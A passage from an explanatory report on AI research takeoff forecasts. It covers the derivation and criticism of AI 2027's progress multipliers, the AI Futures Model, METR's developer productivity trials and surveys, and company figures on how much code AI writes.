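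The same formula turns 19 human years into 0.3 calendar years and 95 into 0.16, matching the published medians. (If the multiplier grew by a steady percentage per calendar month, as in the earlier example, these two steps would take only 0.19 and 0.11 years.) The three medians add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is about a year, because medians of such lopsided distributions don't simply add.

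Most of the calendar time in each step passes while the multiplier is still low, so the starting value matters most. If a superhuman coder sped up research only twofold, the 4 human years would take 0.73 calendar years instead of 0.4. Raising the end value from 25 to 50 would save only about a month.

The simulation varies the human-only times but keeps all four multipliers fixed. Its intervals are wide, with a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100, but they do not reflect uncertainty about the multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the forecast's limitations. They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who expected the first two steps to take 0.55 years and 1 year, compared with 0.3 years each in the simulation.

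### Where the 5 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make the coding in AI research about 100 times faster. Since the rest of the work would not speed up much, they estimated the overall gain by listing ways in which nearly free coding could get more out of the same compute:

| Effect of nearly free coding | Guessed factor | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the most important project all the compute for a while | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
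| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Designing experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sharing blind spots, because all the AIs are copies | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |

The largest factor comes from giving a company's best team all of its compute. Today that team might get 20%. Giving it everything would make it perhaps 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the code for the next experiment. If that code were ready almost at once, the team could run close to five times faster.

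The factors multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this down to 5 and called it a guess. They thought they might have missed some bottlenecks and some benefits, such as better training exercises.

The AI 2027 forecast extended the same method to the superhuman AI researcher by adding factors for better debugging, still smaller experiments and better research taste. This gave a multiplier of 417, which the forecast rejected because it "feels too high". The forecast acknowledges that this is a reason to suspect that the multiplier of 5, which the method gave for the previous milestone, is too high as well.

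### Where the 25 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland based their estimate for the superhuman AI researcher on surveys. They first imagined that every employee worked 30 times faster. Each would then have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time, so the estimate depends on how well researchers cope with scarce compute.

In a Slack survey, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast their work would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 60% of the current pace, and answers ranged from 20% to no slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40%, since research at frontier companies uses more compute. They then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and got 22% of the current pace. Thirty times 22% is 6.6, which they rounded to 7.

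The arithmetic contains a small error. The formula in their footnote, 0.4^(log 30 ÷ log 10), equals 0.26, which would make the factor nearly 8. Their adjustment to the survey affects the result more. With the median answer of 60%, the factor would have been 14 and the final multiplier about 50.

Another result from the same survey suggests a lower number. The six researchers expected ten times more compute to make them only 1.18 times faster, so losing compute would hurt them far more than gaining it would help. If the harm keeps growing as compute gets scarcer, extrapolating at a steady rate from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth is too optimistic. A Twitter poll with 185 responses put the speedup from ten times more compute at between 1.2 and 2 times, but it didn't cover having less compute.

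Three adjustments turn 7 into the final estimate:

- Parallel labor multiplies it by 3. The company has 30 times as many AI researchers as it had people, and they can watch experiments as they run, think harder about each design and pursue work that needs little compute. This is a guess, with a range of 1.5 to 6.
- Talent multiplies it by 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Real companies already employ some of their best people, so they counted half of this gain on a multiplicative scale, which is the square root.
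- Lost diversity multiplies it by about 0.5, because copies of one AI share its blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this a wild guess, and their range runs from roughly a quarter to 0.95.

The product, 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5, is about 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

AI 2027 checked its estimate of the progress multiplier against Forethought's five interviews about 30 fast-thinking copies of each employee. It took the typical answer to be a fivefold speedup of all AI progress, doubled that because it assumed that algorithms supply half of the progress, and multiplied by 2.5 for talent. The result was 24. The forecast described the agreement as surprising and settled on 25.

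The agreement is weaker than it looks. Both calculations use a factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. Before that factor is applied, they estimate almost the same quantity, but the results are 21 (7 × 3) and 10 (5 × 2). The final figures are close only because Kokotajlo and Lifland halved the larger number to account for lost diversity and made no such deduction from the smaller one. The interviews also show the problem that produced 417. When the five researchers estimated the benefits separately, the product was typically about 14, far above the 5 they gave when asked directly.

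Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated the two highest multipliers from the survey of friends, going beyond the human range. When the eight friends considered research taste alone, their median answer was that a company with only top researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as one with only median researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between top and median researchers, so the multiplier rises by 3.25², or about 10, from 25 to 250. The same reasoning would have given a further factor of about 18 for superintelligence, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expected diminishing returns and used 8.

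This assumes that research taste can improve far beyond that of the best human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the difference between good and excellent researchers shows no sign of leveling off at the top, and that human brains are unlikely to be near the limits of intelligence. These arguments make some further improvement likely, but they provide little evidence on whether the next two steps are worth a factor of 10 or 2.

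### The Amdahl's law objection

A multiplier of 2,000 is possible under Amdahl's law only if less than 0.05% of the original work stays at human speed. The blogger Steve Newman made this objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He argued that besides running experiments, AI researchers collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and that some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. In the discussion below the post, Newman imagined 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave little help with ten of them, progress could speed up by a factor of 100 at most.

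Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. By Amdahl's law, AI could at most double the pace of research. But if AI also picks much better experiments, researchers learn more from each one, and progress can more than double even if experiments take just as long. Newman replied that research isn't simply the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, and that AI would probably develop good judgment about experiments late. If AI has no way to judge the quality of creative writing, for instance, better experiments in other areas won't help much.

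Greenblatt gave a different answer, which Newman quotes in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025). He argued that the milestones depend on an AI's weakest relevant skill, so an AI that is very bad at some essential part of the job isn't a superhuman AI researcher. An AI that qualifies is at least as good as people at anything that would hold research up, and it works 30 times faster. Compute could still limit progress, and the survey estimates are meant to account for that.

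Newman accepted this and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. He still found the very large multipliers hard to believe, but acknowledged that this could be a failure of his intuition.

The reply does not support the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder, because people still choose the experiments at that stage. It also makes the milestones harder to reach. Greenblatt expected that a superhuman AI researcher would have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman concluded that the estimates of how long humans alone would take might be too short, particularly for the early milestones, and that someone ought to write down everything that goes into building a new model. Lifland was less worried because he considers research taste a fairly general skill. He also expects abilities to improve together,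 since coding projects that last for months are themselves vague and hard to grade.

One commenter thought that AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. These errors would partly cancel, since calendar time depends on the ratio of human-only time to the multiplier, so a takeoff of about a year wouldn't show that the multipliers had been right.

### An error in the interpolation

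The timelines model also used a gradually rising multiplier to speed up progress toward the superhuman coder. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal projected this multiplier backward and got about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools from 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

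AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) traced this to a bug. The code interpolated the whole multiplier, when Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1. He estimated a multiplier of 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, while the intended method gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The gain from AI at that point was therefore more than twice what he intended, and fixing the bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

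Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median date for a superhuman coder in that version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 but rejected most of titotal's other criticisms, including the view that such an uncertain model shouldn't guide decisions. It argued that the alternative to modeling was intuition alone.

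The takeoff forecast is much less sensitive to this choice because it starts from a multiplier of 5. Interpolating only the part above 1 would lengthen the first step from 0.40 to 0.41 years. The bug had a large effect in the timelines model because multipliers there are close to 1, where a small change in the multiplier means a large change in AI's contribution.

### How the AI Futures Model differs

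In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model. It no longer assigns a multiplier to each milestone in advance. The multiplier comes out of a loop that repeats throughout the simulation:

1. The AI's general level, measured in effective compute, determines how much coding it can automate and how good its research taste is.
2. Coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run, using a production function like those in the previous section.
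3. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. The resulting research makes algorithms more efficient, though each further improvement takes more effort than the last.
5. Better algorithms and larger training runs raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Automated coding helps less and less as experiment compute runs short, which leaves taste to drive the fastest takeoffs.

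The successor model also changed the milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher now only has to match the best human's taste, and no longer has to be 30 times faster or have 30 copies per person.

The group tests whether taste alone could sustain a takeoff by calculating how long each doubling of the multiplier takes compared with the one before, once AI has automated all of AI research. The result depends on how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If each doubling takes less time than the last, progress accelerates without more compute or better coding.

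In AI 2027's forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. With Lifland's median settings for the new model, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months at a ratio of 0.7 and six and a half years at 1.2. Takeoffs in the model are faster than this at the same ratio, because compute keeps growing and automated coding still helps a little.

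The gap between 0.7 and 1.2 comes mostly from how fast AI's taste improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland originally worked backward from their guess about the first human-only time. The new estimate uses data on how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on other measures. This is better grounded, but taste might not improve the way those other abilities did. The starting level is also a guess. Kokotajlo said the group was choosing a score on a coding measure and assuming it corresponded to some level of skill at selecting experiments.

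The uncertainty about taste is large. Doublings speed up in 38% of Lifland's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The model's median takeoff is longer than AI 2027's median of about a year, but the model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as that. It also gives lower chances of very fast and very slow takeoffs, partly because growing compute can sustain a takeoff that would otherwise stall.

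Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. He raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, and because a company with abundant labor could switch to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo adjusted his forecast in the same direction. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and expected little new evidence about takeoff within the following year.

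The new model changed the expected start of a takeoff even more than its length. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the simpler version of the old timelines model to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns. Another year came from treating experiment compute as a separate input. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added a year, and revised estimates of other settings added about one more.

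The two forecasts are linked because the same settings that make AI useful to researchers early also make it useful later. Doublings speed up more sharply than in AI 2027 in 35% of the simulations where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, compared with about 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was real, since a late takeoff would start with far more compute.

### Criticism and updates in 2026

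The model's dates depend heavily on METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to this dependence. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's alternative. One of the 33, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR admires the attempt to model takeoff in detail, but warns that complicated models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand.

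The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The group gave a new version of METR's time horizon measurements as one reason. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly again, and the group said it was somewhat more confident because its modeling and evidence had improved.

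That update's full title includes "uplift and revenue". In December 2025, Kokotajlo had already written that the coding speedup from AI would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons if high-quality studies had measured it every six months for the past few years.

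## METR's trials and surveys of technical workers

Kokotajlo wanted the coding speedup measured every six months. Nobody has done this, but METR has come closest. It ran a randomized trial in early 2025, began a second that August, and surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The trials measure task speedups, and the survey respondents estimated something close to one person's serial labor speedup, so neither measures the research progress multiplier itself.

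### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which had 16 participants. All were experienced programmers on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code each. METR paid them $150 an hour.

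Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, usually tasks of up to two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none, on 136 tasks and had to work without generative AI on the other 110. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their own working times, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

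The developers defined each task before the coin flip, which matters because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one job into several. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, and those counts can rise without anyone getting more done.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. They had expected AI to save time, and afterward they still thought it had. Outside experts, who saw the design but not the results, were further off:

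| | Effect of AI on task time | As a task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so a slowdown is likely but its size is uncertain.

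The developers' forecasts were fairly good in general, with a correlation of about 0.6 with how long tasks took, both with and without AI, but they misjudged how AI would change those times. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some said that AI made the work take less effort, which might have made it feel faster than it was.

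The perceived and measured effects differed by about 40 percentage points. This shows that skilled people can get even the direction of AI's effect wrong after many hours of using it, but the gap is not a standard correction for other surveys. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey and field experiment results for the same people and the same measure.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The models predate coding agents that could finish long projects on their own, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The setting was also hard for AI. Developers lost more time on tasks they already knew well, and they said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Becker and colleagues thought that people starting small projects or working in unfamiliar code might gain a lot, and that more reliable AI could speed up even these experts. By November 2026, Kinniment,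 Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### The trial that developers didn't want to join

METR started its second trial in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks, again with random assignment.

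The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, a speedup of 1.04, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers both figures unreliable. Coding agents spread among open-source developers during 2025, and a growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put off more of them. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

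Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. With AI, eight of them would take 3.6 hours each and the other two would take one hour each. AI would then cut the total from 40 hours to 30.8, a speedup of 1.30. If the developer holds back the two tasks on which AI helps most, the measured speedup is 4 hours divided by 3.6, or 1.11. That is correct for the eight submitted tasks, but it misses almost two thirds of the time saved. The result is also too low if the developers who benefit most refuse to take part.

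Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the no-AI tasks left in the data are unusually quick, which also makes AI look less useful than it is. METR judged this problem to be smaller.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, though some other flaws could bias them in either direction. Developers who ran agents often did unrelated work while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work differed depending on whether they had AI. METR concluded, partly from talking to participants, that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

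In a blog post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data to explore how much the missing tasks could matter. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of the sample, which gave a speedup of about 20%. As TFD acknowledges, this can't really correct for selection, because the data contain nothing about the missing tasks. Those tasks could include much larger savings than any figure in the calculation, such as a job that takes two hours instead of 20, which saves 90% of the time.

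The refusals are some evidence that AI had become useful, and Kwa counts them as a reason to believe in a substantial speedup. But people can be reluctant to give up a tool that doesn't save them time. Many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average.

### Asking 349 people

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI. METR surveyed 349 people between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers of companies or teams. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years but using coding agents for only seven months.

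One question asked about speed, meaning how much longer respondents' tasks would take without AI. Three others asked about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable":

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

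The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x. METR also asked for one of the value estimates at other dates, and the medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027.

The value questions can be checked against each other, and the answers don't fit together well. The question about months is a one-person version of the serial labor speedup, and the question about copies is a version of the parallel labor gain. METR expected the number of copies to be higher, since splitting work among several people makes it less efficient, but it wasn't clearly higher. The answers about months and fractions should imply the same value, because someone who would need two months to do one month's work would produce half as much in one month, but the implied values differed noticeably. Respondents may have been reporting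 a general sense of how useful AI is, regardless of the question.

The people who answered may also be unrepresentative. METR found them through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views about AI are probably overrepresented.

METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and so answered more realistically, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less suited to their work. Seven respondents gave answers of at least 10x to two or more value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

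The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. This seems consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence because it had to estimate the salaries and some people offered more than they earned. Employees also have little reason to pay for gains that go mostly to their employer.

The remembered speedup of 1.3x for March 2025 is another reason for caution. It is close to the 1.25x that developers in the first trial estimated at about that time, when their measured speedup was 0.84x. Those developers overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents in 2026 did the same, their 3x would really be 2x. However, they were different people with more practice and much better tools, so their error could easily be smaller or larger.

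### The dashboard that nobody would have built

METR asked about value because "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI makes them quick, can greatly inflate a speed figure. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI doesn't speed up. In the other four hours, the researcher uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report a speedup of 156 ÷ 40, or 3.9.

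But without AI the researcher wouldn't have built the dashboard, and would have spent those four hours on ordinary work. If the dashboard is as useful as six hours of ordinary work, the week produced the equivalent of 42 hours instead of 40, a 1.05x gain in value.

The error has no upper limit. If the same dashboard would have taken 1,200 hours by hand, the speed figure rises to about 31, but the value is still 1.05x. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) make this point in general terms in *Formal Uplift*. For example, one of them began using an AI agent to build personal apps, which cut months of effort to minutes. It felt like a huge productivity gain, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they had never been worth much to him.

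In METR's ordering, the gain in value lies between the speedup of the old work, here 1x, and the speedup of the new work, 3.9x. That range is too wide to be very useful, and people may not choose their tasks sensibly. Kwa notes that they may write more code partly because AI has made it fun.

A speed figure can also be too low, since AI may let someone do a more important task instead of a less important one. METR had expected many more cases like the dashboard and was surprised that the gap between speed and value in its survey wasn't larger.

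The same problem affects estimates that don't rely on people's impressions. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Dividing this estimate by the time staff spent gave time savings of 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits on the productivity gain. It checked one person's work more closely and found that tasks that would not have happened without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

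The records also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Someone who is four times faster during four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

The person with the largest time savings averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trial compared tasks one at a time, so it may have missed some of what people gain by running agents in parallel. However, the extra tasks people complete this way may be less valuable.

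### A trial inside a frontier lab

A trial at a leading AI company would be much more relevant to takeoff than one with open-source volunteers, whose speed matters less. In a July 2026 note, METR described a comparison of people optimizing AI systems with and without AI help as very informative but difficult to organize.

The company would need researchers who keep working when they are randomly assigned to work without AI. It could try to require this, but that would slow down its own staff, and the slowdown would grow as AI improves. METR has suggested shorter, more intense experiments with better pay. Another option is to assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. This stops people from withholding particular tasks, but it gives them more reason to refuse to take part and requires more participants to detect the same effect.

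Giving everyone the same task solves part of the problem, and in November 2026 METR tried this without asking participants to work by hand. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

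Participants could not hold back tasks or inflate the result with dashboards. But the figure compares one AI model with another, so the speedup over using no AI could be larger. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as working by hand. The task also has an obvious score, unlike much of AI research.

A trial at a lab would therefore need to include work such as choosing and interpreting experiments, and judges would need to rate the value of the results without knowing who had AI. The trial would have to last long enough for people to reorganize their work around several agents. Both groups would also need the same experiment compute per person. Otherwise, researchers with AI could run more experiments by using compute their colleagues would have used, a gain the company couldn't repeat once everyone had AI.

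Even this design would miss some effects that occur across the whole company. Researchers in the no-AI group would still benefit from tools and code that their colleagues had made with AI, so the measured gain would be too small. Other effects would make it too large, because when each person writes more code, others have more to review and combine. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites evidence of this from ordinary software. Demirer and colleagues found that AI coding tools increased finished projects and releases by less than they increased commits, the individual changes that programmers save. Song and colleagues found that open-source projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but also needed more coordination.

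If a trial found that AI doubled the speed of each researcher's labor, the multiplier under Greenblatt's rule would be about 1.5, because the company's experiment compute would not have doubled. But a trial of individuals leaves out research that AI agents do on their own and any gains from reorganizing the company around them. METR similarly says of its survey that even an accurate figure for each person's value would be only a proxy for how much faster AI is advancing.

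Randomizing whole teams would capture some of these effects, but a company can't randomly assign itself to work without AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic looked at the whole organization instead. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigators spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. This approach can pick up effects that a trial of individuals would miss, but it has no comparison group. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and then had to judge separately how much of the change was due to AI.

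## Code written by AI as a sign of acceleration

Counting lines of code is faster and cheaper than running a trial inside an AI company, and several companies announce how much of their code AI writes. The figures are hard to compare because companies count in different ways. Some count suggestions that engineers accept, while others count merged lines, which are lines added to the shared codebase. The broadest counts cover all code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. These counts usually give the highest shares because AI tends to write a larger share of throwaway scripts than of other code.

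### The record since 2024

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, 2024). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) puts the share at around 30% in 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports 50% by fall 2025 and 75% by April 2026.

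Google counts new code as AI-generated if AI writes it and engineers then review and approve it, which is close to counting accepted suggestions. But according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), Pichai said that engineers used to write prompts for AI to complete and now supervise teams of agents. The same percentage of AI-generated code could therefore reflect much more help from AI in 2026 than in 2024.

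OpenAI has been less precise. The news item *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that "Codex users" wrote almost all of the company's new code. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, so this claim includes any code its users wrote by hand. In spring 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put AI's share at about 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026), which doesn't explain how the share was measured.

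Anthropic gives the clearest definition, counting the share of merged lines that Claude wrote. That share was in the low single digits, in percent, before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files that other software generated automatically. Its leaders have said 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's report contains both numbers, and The Decoder put the higher one in its headline.

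Some of the most striking figures describe one person or one team. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. By October 2026, Claude was writing about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

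### Scoring the 90% prediction

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September at the latest, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all code. He didn't say how to measure AI's share of code, and he didn't limit the prediction to his own company.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (Greenblatt, Redwood Research, October 2025) estimated the shares of code written by AI at Anthropic from public statements and private conversations. The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction for the industry as a whole, and Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but Claude's estimates are so far below 90% that their exact values hardly matter.

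| What counts as code | AI's share in fall 2025 | 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| All code, across the industry | About 40% | No |
| Code in production, across the industry | 20% to 25% | No |
| New code at Google that engineers approved | About 50% | No |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| Merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly |

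Amodei said that October that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams". The table supports the second statement.

Greenblatt expected the AI-written share of merged lines at Anthropic to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after Amodei's prediction. After fourteen months, the published share was "more than 80%". Excluding lines produced by automatic tools, the share may have been closer to 90%. If those tools produced half of the remaining 20%, Claude wrote 80 of every 90 lines written by a person or an AI, or 89%. By this count, Amodei predicted the direction correctly but was off by most of a year on the date.

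### Why 90% can go with almost any speedup

The speedup can vary widely even when AI writes 90% of an engineer's code. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand. If AI now writes 90 of them, but checking and correcting those 90 takes as long as typing them did, the speedup is 1. If the engineer still writes 100 lines by hand and AI adds 900 lines of charts and tools that hardly anyone needs, the speedup is barely above 1. If those 900 lines were as useful as the first 100, the engineer would be producing ten times as much useful code. The speedup can also be below 1, as it was in METR's first trial.

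Greenblatt guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, engineers would be less than twice as productive, mostly because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Staff might also use AI more than necessary to learn how it works or to test their own product. A reader replied that if AI wrote 90% of the merged code, they would be surprised if engineers were less than four times as productive, since engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge.

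A high share doesn't even show that engineers like the result. 404 Media (2026) reported that while Pichai was announcing the 75% share, Google employees were posting memes on an internal message board about how AI made their coding harder. The memes don't measure how common this view was, and people who are happy with a tool have less reason to make them. Google also reported that agents and developers finished a complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. This figure is more informative because it measures a task speedup, but it covers a single task that Google chose to publicize.

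Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share is much lower than Claude's share of the code, and probably more relevant to automation. But it can't be converted into a speedup either, because work that Claude leads could go faster or slower than the same work led by a person.

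### Eight times as much code

The amount of code each person produces can keep growing even after AI's share of that code nears 100%. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024. The company's figures, which Kwa analyzed in July 2026, show output at 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, so its share can't have doubled by the second quarter of 2026, while output more than tripled.

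Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to inflate the count.

Code has multiplied elsewhere too. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, received about a billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate. The productivity of programmers worldwide surely rose by a smaller factor.

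Anthropic's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. People who hand most of their coding to Claude are unlikely to also write 60% more by hand. Much of that 20% is probably Claude's untraced work or automatically generated files, and those files may account for some of the eightfold growth.

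### From code to research

Kwa tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. The quantity he estimates, which he writes as U, is the serial labor speedup. In the Cobb-Douglas version:

U = M^β

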